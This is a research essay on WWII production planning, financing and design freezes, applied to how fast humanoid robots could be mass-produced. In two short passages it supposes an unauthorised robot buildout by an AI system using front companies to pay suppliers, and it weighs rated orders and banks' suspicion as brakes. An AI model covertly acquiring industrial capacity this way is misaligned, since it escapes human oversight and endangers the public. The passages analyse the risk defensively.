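This worked only while top ratings were scarce. An official who gave a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late, so officials gave out A-1 freely. Main contractors could also rate the orders they placed with subcontractors, and they had the same reason to choose A-1. Once nearly everything was A-1, a steel mill could no longer use the rating to decide which order to fill first. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the rating as a "hunting license" for materials.

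In November 1941 the government divided the A-1 priority rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Officials now had higher grades to assign, but their reasons for assigning them had not changed. By the spring of 1942 the system had broken down.

The War Production Board then tried the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer had to report its contracts and its stocks of materials, and the Board decided what the manufacturer could buy. This took the power to assign priority ratings to raw material orders away from the main contractors. Officials in Washington also had to process detailed reports from thousands of companies and cover a long list of materials, including many chemicals. The Board had too few staff and too little time to organise them, and the plan failed within months.

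### The feasibility dispute

Even a perfect ranking of orders would not have shown whether the country could fill them all. In March 1942 Simon Kuznets, an economist on the Board's planning staff, warned that the weapons programme required more than the economy could produce.

A production programme that is too large can reduce how much factories finish. Steel goes into plants that won't be completed in time, and nearly finished weapons wait for one component. In July 1942 the government had to cut back shipbuilding, one of its most urgent programmes, because yards were short of steel plate, valves, turbines and engines. Robot production could stall in the same way if manufacturers built humanoids faster than they could get reducers.

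Army leaders resisted because they did not want civilian economists deciding how many weapons they could have, and because they doubted the statistics. In the autumn the Joint Chiefs of Staff finally cut the programme for 1943 from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. The Board counted $79.8 billion of munitions, war construction and new facilities for that year. The match suggests that the economists were about right, though it does not prove that $80 billion was the limit, since factories were working to the reduced target.

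Kuznets raised the problem in March, but persuading the military to accept a cut took more than six months, longer than the calculations had taken.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board still needed a way to keep thousands of separate orders within the supply of metal. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined it in the autumn of 1942, produced one within six weeks. Time described his scheme as vertical, meaning that each agency would pass materials down to its contractors. Under the previous plan, every producer had applied for its own materials.

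The Controlled Materials Plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and it worked like this:

1. Each claimant agency, such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal its programmes needed.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
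4. The contractors passed part of their allotments on to subcontractors. Each allotment had a number, which worked as a ration ticket.
5. The mills filled orders that came with a valid number and reported their shipments to the Board.

Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Companies that sold ordinary components to many customers got their allotments directly from the Board. The Board announced the plan in November 1942, started it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. By then fourteen agencies were receiving allotments every quarter, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

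The figures for the last quarter of 1943, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff take from the Board's reports, show the plan in operation.

| Metal | Agencies requested | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors | Estimated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 364 | 331 | 345 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 728 | 686 | 782 |

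Agencies asked for about 27% more carbon steel than the mills could supply, partly because they expected the Board to cut their requests. But they then passed on less metal than they had been allotted and, for aluminium and copper, less than the mills could supply. Agencies would not usually leave allotments unused if metal were badly short, so the worst of the shortage was probably over by late 1943.

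### Central planning or a gold rush?

For decades most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing the war effort. The journalist Eliot Janeway noted in 1951 that munitions output had nearly doubled between 1942, before the plan, and 1943, when it took effect. The Army's official history, by R. Elberton Smith, compared the plan's launch with D-Day.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this against monthly figures. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. They found no general acceleration afterwards, and their statistical estimate of the plan's effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Companies probably had not reacted in advance either. Few people trusted the new system after so many others had failed, and a company that did expect rationing would have had a reason to hoard steel.

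Shipyards should have gained the most from the plan, because they used large amounts of carbon steel, probably the scarcest of the three metals. Their output per hour of labour rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its peak later that year. The plan contributed at most that much, since long runs of the same ship were making the yards more efficient anyway. The office that allocated aluminium parts to aircraft makers overstated its needs and got less than it asked for. For about six months it did not cut its aircraft programme to match, but aircraft output kept rising.

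Landon-Lane and Rockoff prefer to compare the mobilisation with the California gold rush. The government offered to pay well for weapons, and companies and workers hurried to earn the money. After-tax corporate profits rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. This fits what many businessmen said at the time. *Readjustments Required Within Industry* (1941), a statement from the month of Pearl Harbor, argues that the country must depend on industrial managers to direct production, within aims that the government sets.

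The evidence against the Controlled Materials Plan is strong, but it does not show that government orders mattered as little as the gold rush comparison suggests. The plan started in 1943, so it cannot explain the growth of 1942. The ban on new cars did start in 1942, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff do not test its effect. The gold miners of 1849 also had no government closing other businesses and sending them the workers and materials. The most reasonable reading is that managers and engineers made the weapons because the federal government paid them to, that legal orders removed some of the competition for the workers and materials they needed, and that detailed central planning added little.

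This makes the lack of a central plan less of a handicap for robots than the older histories imply. The lack of power to stop competing production could still matter, though the evidence does not show how much.

### What an AI planner would still lack

AI could help with a staffing problem that held back both wartime plans. The Production Requirements Plan failed partly because the Board could not process the paperwork. Eberstadt's files on its successor deal almost entirely with recruitment, because few people who understood materials control wanted to move to Washington. An AI system could read every company's reports overnight and recalculate the allotments each morning.

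Getting honest reports would be harder for the system. During the war, officials gave out too many top ratings to protect themselves, and agencies asked for too much steel because they expected cuts. A better algorithm would still work from inflated requests. An AI planner could check those requests against stock records, deliveries and machine data, but companies would have to give it access. In the war, companies reported to the Board because they were required to.

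Buyers also lack a government's authority over other companies. A company can close one of its own car lines to make robots, as Tesla has done, but it cannot order Toyota to do the same. An AI system might calculate that the world would have more robots if a gear maker stopped supplying factory automation and supplied humanoid makers instead, but the gear maker would still have contracts and regular customers to serve.

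Money can replace some of this authority. If robots are as profitable as Todd expects, their makers could outbid other buyers for motors and gears, and car companies would want to convert without any order. They would fear being left behind if they kept making cars, the opposite of their fear in 1941. But outbidding takes time where suppliers have long contracts, and it mostly raises prices where nobody can expand supply quickly. It also depends on robots being very profitable early on. A government that wanted robots for strategic reasons before they paid for themselves would need large subsidies or compulsion.

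### What American law could compel

The main American law of this kind today is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other work (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Federal agencies still do this with priority ratings (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025). The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying a rated order makes it late for another customer, which is a protection no private buyer can offer a gear maker.

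A rated order could move a robot maker to the front of a supplier's queue. It would be less useful for converting a car plant, because the government's rules ordinarily let a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, but the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so the case doesn't show that an order could make an unwilling company convert a plant.

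The government can also control how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market, but only if the President finds that the material is critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship for civilian buyers. If magnets or bearings met both conditions, the government could allocate them much as it allocated copper in 1943.

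Congress let several of the original Defense Production Act's powers expire in 1953, including those to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Congress may narrow the Act again. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A President could still meet the first condition without asking Congress, by declaring a national emergency. A version from Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also limit control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

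Congress is currently renewing the Act through short-term extensions. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025. The latest extension is part of a stopgap funding law that runs to 11 December 2026 (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). At the end of November, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a senator who expected another stopgap to last until February or March.

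Recent presidents have often used the Defense Production Act to pay companies instead of giving them orders. When Trump invoked it for oil in October 2026, he authorised financial incentives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that a wartime law has become a way to subsidise favoured industries. When the Pentagon wanted car makers to help with weapons in 2026, it opened talks with them.

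None of this firmly limits an open, state-backed buildout. Roosevelt did not have all his wartime powers in 1940 either, and Congress passed the Second War Powers Act less than four months after Pearl Harbor. A government that came to see robots as the key to a war could probably get new powers faster than its factories could use them, but it would have no such case for new powers if it saw robots as a promising consumer product.

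### What China could compel

China's government has more ways to direct industry in peacetime. It owns several of the largest car makers, so it could tell them to convert a line without using an emergency law. State banks and local governments can also offer robot companies credit and land. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources, but only after the legislature's standing committee declares a mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security.

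Beijing has also shown that it can cut off supplies quickly. In 2025 it banned exports of many critical minerals (RealClearDefense, *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains*, 2026). The article argues for buying less from China, but the bans are not in dispute. Controls on magnets, which robot motors need, could slow an American buildout even if the government had every legal power at home.

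Stopping exports is easier than reorganising an industry, however. China's central government has spent years trying to reduce excess capacity in car-making, but local governments have kept weak companies going for the jobs and taxes they provide, and much of the excess remains. A war or a declared national priority might overcome that resistance, as Pearl Harbor did in Detroit, but in ordinary times Beijing cannot close production lines at will.

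Each government would also command only part of the industry that Todd counts. The United States makes about 10 million vehicles a year and China more than 30 million. On Todd's assumptions, converting every American plant would give about 90 million robots a year, and converting every Chinese plant about 300 million. His total of one billion would require either that competing governments convert their industries at the same time or that robots be profitable enough for companies everywhere to switch by choice.

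These powers could also delay an unauthorised buildout. If a government placed rated orders for its own robots or weapons, suppliers would have to fill those before orders from the AI system's front companies.

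## Who paid for the risk of building new capacity?

In the summer of 1940, the American government had money for aircraft but found few companies willing to take it. Seven weeks after Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Many people thought the aircraft makers were on strike against the government.

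### Why companies held back

The dispute was partly about profits. Congress had just lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and the makers refused to sign at that rate. They also worried about paying for new factories. A factory takes years to earn back its cost, and the United States was not yet at war. If the emergency ended after two years, a company that had doubled its floor space would have empty buildings and a loan to repay. The aircraft makers had little capital and had relied on small orders for years, so few could have covered the loss.

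Tax rules added to the risk. The makers said they would need 16 to 20 years to deduct the cost of a new plant from their taxable profits. A company could deduct the remaining cost sooner only if it abandoned the plant for good, and only in the year it did so. That deduction would be worth little if the company's orders had just stopped. Allen (1944), in *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, explains that companies wanted their deductions while profits were high.

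Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt note in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* that after Pearl Harbor many businessmen still feared a flooded postwar market, which limited how much capacity they added.

### How the government took on the risk

In October 1940 Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off emergency plants over five years. The faster write-off helped, but companies still paid much of the cost. At a tax rate of 40%, for example, writing off a $10 million plant saves $4 million in tax, and the company has to earn the other $6 million from the plant. Many companies and banks continued to decline to finance new plants.

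An act of June 1940 also let the government advance up to 30% of a contract's cost, so that a manufacturer could buy land, buildings and tools before it delivered anything (Bokel and Clark, *Acquisition in World War II*). An advance helped a company that was short of cash, but it did not guarantee further orders.

Next the government offered to pay for the plants themselves. Under an emergency plant facilities contract, a company borrowed the money and built the plant, and the government repaid the full cost in at most five yearly instalments. The government then owned the plant unless the company chose to buy it. These contracts covered only $342 million of new plant, according to *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White, 1949). Far more money went through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that bought plants and machinery and leased them to companies.

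The Corporation's first lease, in September 1940, was with the car maker Packard, which had agreed to build Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engines. The Corporation paid $8 million for machinery and Britain paid $16 million, because Britain was to receive two engines for every one that went to the United States. Packard owed $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the American government. At the planned 800 engines a month, the rent would have repaid the Corporation in about 20 months. If orders had stopped after six months, Packard would have owed no more rent, and the Corporation would have kept the machines but recovered less than a third of its money.

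*Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (Henderson, 1946) reports that the Corporation had authorised projects worth $8.97 billion by the end of 1945. The government directly financed about two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion that the country spent on industrial plant during the war, and 89% of the $3.84 billion spent on aircraft plants. The tax write-off could have encouraged at most the remaining third of the spending on industrial plant, about $8 billion.

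In the First World War, the government directly financed only about a tenth of new plant. White explains that this figure understates the government's role because the War Department often let companies add the cost of a plant to the price of the supplies, so the public paid for plants that the companies kept. Officials in 1940 tried to prevent this by keeping plant costs out of supply contracts.

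The companies had been right to worry about surplus plants. By September 1947 the Corporation's parent had transferred about $4.6 billion of industrial property to the agency that disposed of surplus war assets, and the agency had sold only about a third of it.

### Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts

A company with a government-built factory could still lose money on what it made there. In a fixed-price contract, the buyer specifies every part in advance, companies bid for the work, and the winner keeps any saving or pays for any overrun. Such a contract is difficult to use for a new bomber, because nobody knows what it will cost and the design is likely to change. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repaid the maker's costs and added an agreed fee, so the government bore the risk of that uncertainty.

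Suppose that both sides expect a job to cost 100 and agree on a profit of 5. The maker's profit then depends on the final cost and the type of contract:

| Final cost | Profit at a fixed price of 105 | Profit with a fixed fee of 5 | Profit with a fee of 5% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 130 | −25 | 5 | 6.5 |

If costs rise from 100 to 130, the cost-plus maker receives 135 and keeps its fee of 5. The fixed-price maker receives 105 and loses 25, five times the profit it had hoped for. A company that sees this risk may refuse the job, spend months studying the costs, or ask for a higher price. If costs of 100 and 130 are equally likely, it needs a price of 120 to earn 5 on average, and it would still lose 10 if costs reached 130. Under cost-plus, the government would also pay 120 on average, but it could spread cost overruns over thousands of contracts.

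German construction companies responded to this risk early in the war by persuading officials either to use cost-plus contracts or to add a risk premium to the fixed price (Streb 2009, *Negotiating contract types and contract clauses in the German construction industry*).

Cost-plus gives the maker little reason to economise. If the maker finds a way to do the job for 120 instead of 130, the government saves 10 and the maker earns nothing extra. The maker may even prefer to keep surplus engineers on the job if they will help it win the next contract. A fee set as a percentage of cost is worse, because the maker earns more from every overrun. The United States used percentage fees in the First World War and banned them in the Second.

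As manufacturers gained experience, they often found that a job cost less than anyone had estimated. The Renegotiation Act let the government change the terms of existing contracts, which recovered some of the excess profit. But a company that expects to hand back its savings has less reason to cut costs, even under a fixed-price contract.

Changing the type of contract once costs are known makes more sense. *The Jetmakers* describes this as the plan for aircraft after the war. The government would pay costs plus a fixed fee while nobody could estimate the cost to within 30%, then negotiate fixed prices for later batches.

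### Did this make production faster?

*Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) found that labour productivity at seven German aircraft makers that had worked at fixed prices since 1937 grew by about 17% a year in 1938 and 1939. Officials based those prices mainly on the costs of earlier batches and still paid cost-plus for prototypes and repairs.

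A company could therefore expand production of an aircraft it already knew how to make without a cost-plus contract. These contracts probably mattered more for companies taking on a new product, as American car makers did.

The stalled contracts of 1940 are the best evidence that risk could hold up production. But the War Department avoided part of the delay that August by authorising manufacturers to start buying tools, materials and other equipment before the contracts were ready.

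Britain and France had already shown that a buyer could get American factories built without legal power over the companies. By February 1941 they had committed about $123 million to expanding plants and speeding up production. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines, mostly before the United States enlarged its own programme in June 1940. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that their money brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year.

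Most of the American government's money came later. The Corporation's parent and its subsidiaries authorised about $2.1 billion of plant and equipment by the end of 1941, then another $4.2 billion in the first half of 1942. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Until then, enlarged older plants made most of the aircraft. Public financing can therefore explain some of the output in 1943 and 1944, but much less of the early growth.

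A new plant did not guarantee output either. The government spent more than $23 million on a factory in New Orleans for Higgins Aircraft, which produced two transport planes before the war ended. By the end of 1943 the country clearly had more munitions plants than it needed, but deliveries still ran late because of poor management and shortages of materials and workers.

The evidence does not separate the effect of the fixed fee from that of the free factories. The factories probably mattered more, because a company could start work before agreeing a price but could not make bombers without somewhere to build them. The fee and the factories each removed a reason to wait, but they could not speed up a company that was short of aluminium or badly run.

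### Who would pay for robot factories?

Robot makers face a somewhat different risk from aircraft makers in 1940, who had plenty of orders but feared that the orders would stop. A company building a factory for humanoid robots today doesn't know when large orders will start, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. If that changes, demand could last for decades.

Large technology companies could carry much of this risk themselves. Tesla said in January 2026 that it expected to spend more than $20 billion on capital projects that year, a total that also covers cars, batteries and computing. A company of that size can survive a failed robot factory. It can also pay a supplier to expand, as Britain and France did. Unlike a government at war, it can stop investing if the robots look unprofitable.

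Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and hope that the gains from one will cover the losses many times over. This approach suits humanoid start-ups, and some factory capacity, such as Agility's RoboFab, already exists well ahead of sales. Venture investors have less reason to finance a gear maker, whose profits are likely to be modest even if robots succeed.

Chinese local governments can tolerate losses for longer, as they have with weak car companies. But each may back its own robot maker. In November 2025 China's national planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid companies, many with similar products. Funding split among so many companies may pay for many small assembly lines but not for the gears they would all need.

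In an open buildout, a government could revive the wartime leases or promise to buy robots for several years, much as the Pentagon's 2026 framework agreements do for missiles. An unauthorised buildout would have no such support. The AI system could still pay suppliers to expand, but suppliers and banks would question large advance payments from an unknown front company.

### Will suppliers build ahead of orders?

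Suppliers may be more reluctant than robot makers to build new capacity. The type of humanoid that Denain and Rivière analyse needs about six planetary reducers, a common kind of precision gear unit, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. At that rate, the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 would have used about 3% of a year's output. A gear maker that doubles its factory for humanoids is therefore relying on demand that hardly exists yet.

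Chinese gear makers accept low margins and are investing aggressively to expand, according to Denain and Rivière. Denain and Rivière expect total reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with the industry's current plans. Those plans don't show how much of the new capacity already has committed buyers, and a company can slow its expansion if orders disappoint. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, but someone would have to finance the capacity beyond current plans.

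An established supplier may also prefer to keep supply scarce. In 1940 Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers rather than share the work. Officials often had to press such companies to accept new competitors.

The American government has already taken on some of the risk of building magnet capacity. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and promised to ensure that all the magnets from its planned factory would be bought. Rare-earth producers outside China had good reason to want such a guarantee, because cheaper Chinese supply could put them out of business even if demand grew.

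Investors might not need such guarantees if robots could do human work. Denain and Rivière assume that such a leap in ability would create so much demand that capital would "essentially no longer be a constraint". Todd's estimate of very high early margins also suggests that capital would be easy to raise. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 100,000 robots a year. A profit of $20,000 on each robot would repay the cost in six months, and few investors would ask for a guarantee. At $1,000 a robot, repayment would take ten years, and competition could push profits towards that level as more factories opened.

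This reply is convincing for factories that companies start building after the robots have been shown to work. But those factories would take months or years to build. To have them ready sooner, someone must pay for them while the robots might still fail. High profits for robot makers do not automatically reach the companies that make the gears.

The wartime government cheaply handled a similar problem with machine tools. It placed about $1.9 billion of advance orders so that toolmakers could start work before they had customers, and it cancelled each order when the maker sold the tool to someone else. Henderson reports that the government ended up paying for less than $3 million of unsold tools. The war made demand for those tools almost certain, so the same promise to gear makers would be riskier. A large technology company or a government could still make that promise, and would lose heavily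 only if the robots failed to sell.

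## Were the wartime weapons finished designs?

Paying for a factory early is only useful if the maker knows what to build in it. Copying products that already worked partly explains how quickly American companies produced cargo ships and aircraft engines during the war, though even those designs needed months of redrawing. The B-29 bomber went into production before its engines were reliable, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

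| Product | Design began | First working example | First from American volume production | Large-scale output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ship | 1940, from a British ship of 1939 | December 1941 | December 1941 | 1943 |
| Merlin engine at Packard | Early 1930s, in Britain | 1933 in Britain, May 1941 at Packard | August 1941 | 1942 |
| B-24 bomber at Willow Run | Early 1939 | December 1939 | 1942 | 1944 |
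| B-29 bomber | 1940 | September 1942 | 1943 | Late 1944 |
| Synthetic rubber for tyres | 1920s, in Germany | About 1930, in Germany | April 1942 | 1944 |

### The Liberty ship

American yards built Liberty ships to replace cargo ships that German submarines were sinking. In late 1940 Britain ordered 60 ships from the United States, using a design based on a simple cargo ship that a Sunderland yard had built in 1939. The US Maritime Commission adapted that design for its own programme in January 1941. The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took eight months from keel-laying to delivery. In 1943 a typical ship took around six weeks, and the yards delivered about 100 a month.

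The ship's engine was an even older design than its hull. Turbines would have made the ship faster, but turbines and their reduction gears were scarce and the Navy needed them. The Commission chose a triple-expansion steam engine, a nineteenth-century type that many more companies could build, and accepted a speed of about 11 knots. A robot maker that could not get enough reducers might similarly sell a robot with fewer joints.

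The ship was a proven design, but the American yards built it by an unproven method. British yards left many details to experienced craftsmen, so American naval architects had to produce far more detailed drawings for crews who had never built a ship. The American yards also welded the hulls instead of riveting them. Welding was faster and easier to teach, but a crack could run through a welded hull without stopping at a joint, and a few ships broke in two. Investigators blamed square hatch corners, where cracks began, and steel that turned brittle in the cold. The yards then had to strengthen ships already at sea.

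### Packard's copy of the Merlin

Rolls-Royce first ran its Merlin engine in 1933, and by 1940 it powered the Spitfire. *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin* (McCutcheon, 2026), a chronology based on US Army records, reports that Chrysler examined a Merlin in May 1940 and concluded that designing a new engine would be quicker than producing this one. Chrysler then designed its own engine, which did not fly until 1945 and never entered production. Packard's copy of the Merlin was ready years earlier, though the comparison is not quite fair because Chrysler's engine was larger and more ambitious.

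The Army wanted the Merlin XX, a new version of the engine with a better supercharger, the compressor that feeds an engine air at high altitude. In June 1940 American officers had heard of only one Merlin XX that had flown. Colonel Oliver Echols, who handled the purchase, complained that they were negotiating "without the slightest idea as to what we are trying to buy". Ford was the first choice to build it but refused to make engines for Britain. Officials then told Ford to give its drawings and sample engine to Packard.

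Packard could not send those drawings to its machinists unchanged. Mass production needs parts that fit any engine without hand-finishing, so the drawings must state how much each dimension may vary. Stanley Hooker, a Rolls-Royce engineer, remembered that Ford's British company found the Rolls-Royce tolerances too loose for this and redrew the engine. The forum post *Spitfire/Hurricane etc and drop tanks* retells his account, but people often mistakenly tell the story about Packard. Grace's Guide's *Packard Merlin* disputes the popular claim that Packard redesigned the engine.

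Packard's draftsmen nevertheless spent the winter of 1940–41 adapting the design, according to the label on Detroit Public Library's photograph *Men working at drafting tables for production of Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX*. The engine had to suit two air forces. McCutcheon recounts that Packard changed the mountings and drives to fit American propeller governors, generators and fuel pumps. Except on those accessories, it kept the British screw threads, which it had to make special taps and dies to cut.

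In March 1941 Army officers listed the problems that could delay production. Machine tools were arriving late, and Packard had originally received incorrect and outdated drawings. McCutcheon reports that Britain had also sent 900 design changes in February alone. Rolls-Royce was still improving an engine that had been in service for years, so the design Packard was copying kept changing. In April an Army inspector recommended that the United States not mass-produce any more foreign engines if it had a comparable American one, even if it was still experimental.

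The first Packard Merlin engine ran in May 1941 for six and a half minutes, until its supercharger blades began to rub. Production began on 2 August, according to Detroit Public Library's *Packard engineers checking a Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin XX engine*. Packard said in its publicity that it went from blueprint to production in forty weeks, but production began just over 13 months after the company said it was willing to take the job. Full production followed in 1942 (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Packard V-1650 Merlin*), and Packard built about 55,000 engines.

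Packard had a lot of help building the Merlin engine. Engineers from Rolls-Royce's Derby works were at Packard from the start, and its first version of the engine had a two-piece cylinder block that made production much simpler, as Aircraft Production's *Packard-Built Merlins* (1943) explains. Packard had also made aircraft engines before.

The engine was good enough to mass-produce before its design was finished, and small faults continued after it entered service. In early 1942 oil was collecting in the carburettor and upsetting the fuel mixture, and mechanics had to grease the coolant pump after every five hours of flight. In the same month that the Army issued the greasing instructions, it told Packard to expect orders for 14,000 more engines, McCutcheon notes.

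### The B-24 at Willow Run

The B-24 was a working aircraft before Ford agreed to make it. Consolidated Aircraft flew the prototype in December 1939, and in March 1941 Ford received a contract for 800 complete bombers and 1,200 kits of parts for other plants to assemble (Business Insider).

Ford had had little chance to practise making weapons. Before the war the Air Corps wanted to give car companies educational orders, small contracts that would let them learn to make a weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. Aircraft makers objected, and the War Department deferred to them until 1940. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that $11 million of the $14.5 million provided for these orders came only in 1941, when Ford, Chrysler and Hudson were already preparing to build heavy bombers.

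Ford needed new blueprints and custom-made tools for Willow Run. Aircraft makers often shaped metal with soft dies, which they could cheaply melt down and recast when a part changed. Ford used hard steel dies, as it did for car bodies. A steel die could stamp thousands of identical parts, but a small design change could make it useless. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that Ford's methods depended on a fixed design and that each modification required slow, expensive changes to the assembly line. The Air Forces kept asking for modifications as crews learned what they needed in combat, and critics began calling the plant "Will it Run".

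Senator Truman visited Willow Run in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports that after the second visit, members of his committee blamed the production delay on a shortage of workers as well as design changes. More than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces, and the plant then employed 30,000. A factory that loses workers this quickly has to keep training new ones, so Willow Run would have increased production slowly even without design changes.

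Accounts differ on when the plant produced its first bomber. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2 And How Many Did It* dates the start of production to 15 May 1942, while Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II* says Ford completed its first aircraft on 1 October. The plant delivered only 24 bombers in 1942. Charles E. Wilson, a vice chairman of the War Production Board (not the General Motors president of the same name), later promised 500 a month "by the time the next snow flies".

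Ford had split the B-24 into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones so that crews could work on many of them at once. By April 1944 a bomber was coming off the line every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. That rate, kept up day and night, would have produced more than 8,000 bombers a year, but Willow Run delivered 3,991 complete aircraft in 1944, or about 11 a day. In February 1943 Edsel Ford, the company's president, had expected 20 bombers a day before the end of the year. Even if the plant had shipped all 1,893 of its wartime kits in 1944, it would have averaged only about 16 a day.

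Ford's method therefore worked, but not until three years after the contract. Hard tooling depended on a stable design, and the design kept changing during the war.

### The B-29

The Air Corps asked companies for designs for a very long-range bomber in January 1940. In May 1941, two months after Ford's B-24 contract, it placed its first production order for Boeing's B-29. By the plane's first flight in September 1942, it had ordered more than 1,600.

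The B-29 combined several features that no American bomber had yet used in large numbers: pressurised crew compartments, remote-controlled aiming for most of its guns, and a powerful new Wright engine, the R-3350. Although Wright had first run the engine in 1937, it still overheated, and its magnesium parts could burn fiercely. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype, killing all 11 people on board and about 20 on the ground. Hangar Thirteen, a group that writes about the B-17, attributes the B-29's engine trouble to rushed development.

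By then the government had committed to four assembly plants and a network of engine factories for the B-29. Stopping production would have meant losing workers, many of them newly trained, and delaying the bombing of Japan. Production went ahead, and officials sent the aircraft from the factories to modification centres, where mechanics corrected faults and added equipment that had not been ready in time. The plants had delivered nearly 100 B-29s by the end of 1943, but fewer than 20 were fit to fly.

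In March 1944 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, went to Kansas to see the first B-29 units leave for Asia and found none of their aircraft ready. He ordered parts and people to the Kansas airfields ahead of almost everything else. Boeing sent hundreds of workers from its production lines, and mechanics changed engines and rewired aircraft outdoors in the snow. The work, which crews called the Battle of Kansas, took about five weeks and got about 150 aircraft ready to go overseas. The B-29 flew its first combat mission in June, but engine fires and overheating remained a danger for months afterwards.

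Finishing the design before starting production would probably have taken longer. Willow Run took 37 months to go from its contract to producing an aircraft every 63 minutes. If the government had ordered no B-29s until the prototype flew, and its plants had taken as long as Willow Run, they would have reached full speed in October 1945, after the war had ended. Overlapping design and production saved the Air Forces time, but it also led to rework, idle aircraft and crashes.

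### Synthetic rubber

The United States made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 750,000 tons in 1944. Denain and Rivière point out that even with huge sums of government money, it took four years to build the industry from almost nothing.

The American synthetic rubber industry was new, but its main product was a rubber that German chemists had made from butadiene and styrene around 1930. Germany was producing it on a large scale before the war. American companies knew the general method and had made small amounts of their own. After Pearl Harbor they agreed to share their research and use one standard recipe. Firestone produced the first bale from the government's programme in April 1942.

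Much of the remaining delay was over ingredients. Butadiene could be made from oil or grain alcohol, and in 1942 oil companies and farm-state politicians fought over which the government should pay for. The alcohol plants were quicker to start, but the oil-based plants were cheaper to run. Someone planning a robot buildout could face the same choice for motors or gears, between a method that works soon and one that will be cheaper later.

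The four years also include a slow start. In 1940 and most of 1941 the government planned only a few small plants, because natural rubber was still arriving from Asia. Large-scale output came little more than two years after Pearl Harbor, about as long as the Liberty ship took. But rubber is easier to standardise than a bomber, because a chemical plant can follow one recipe for years and improve it without new dies for thousands of parts. The standard synthetic rubber was poorly suited to heavy truck tyres, which still needed some natural rubber to keep from overheating.

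### Freezing a design or improving it

Every mass manufacturer has to choose when to stop changing the product. If it freezes the design early, it can order tools and train workers for jobs that will stay the same, but it will make thousands of copies of any mistake. If it keeps improving the design, it must repeatedly stop the line and discard tools and parts. Later changes usually cost more because the factory has more tools and half-finished parts that fit only the old version.

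Freezing the Merlin engine's design let Packard build thousands of useful engines in 1942, but it delayed a better version. In May 1941 a Rolls-Royce representative said he expected a new two-stage supercharger to give the engine 1,130 horsepower at 30,000 feet. The version Packard was about to produce could give about the same power only up to 19,000 feet. Curtiss wanted the better engine for a new fighter, but in July the Army told Curtiss that Packard could not develop it yet because Packard was still getting the first version into production. Packard had a two-stage engine on test by January 1942 but did not produce it in quantity until 1943. According to Aircraft Production, the new engine raised the P-51 Mustang's ceiling by more than two miles.

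Factories could reduce the cost of design changes by making them in batches. The Air Forces divided production into blocks of aircraft with the same specification, and factories introduced changes at the start of each new block. But some changes were too urgent to wait for the next block, and some units needed equipment that others didn't. An aircraft going to Alaska, for example, needed different equipment from one going to North Africa.

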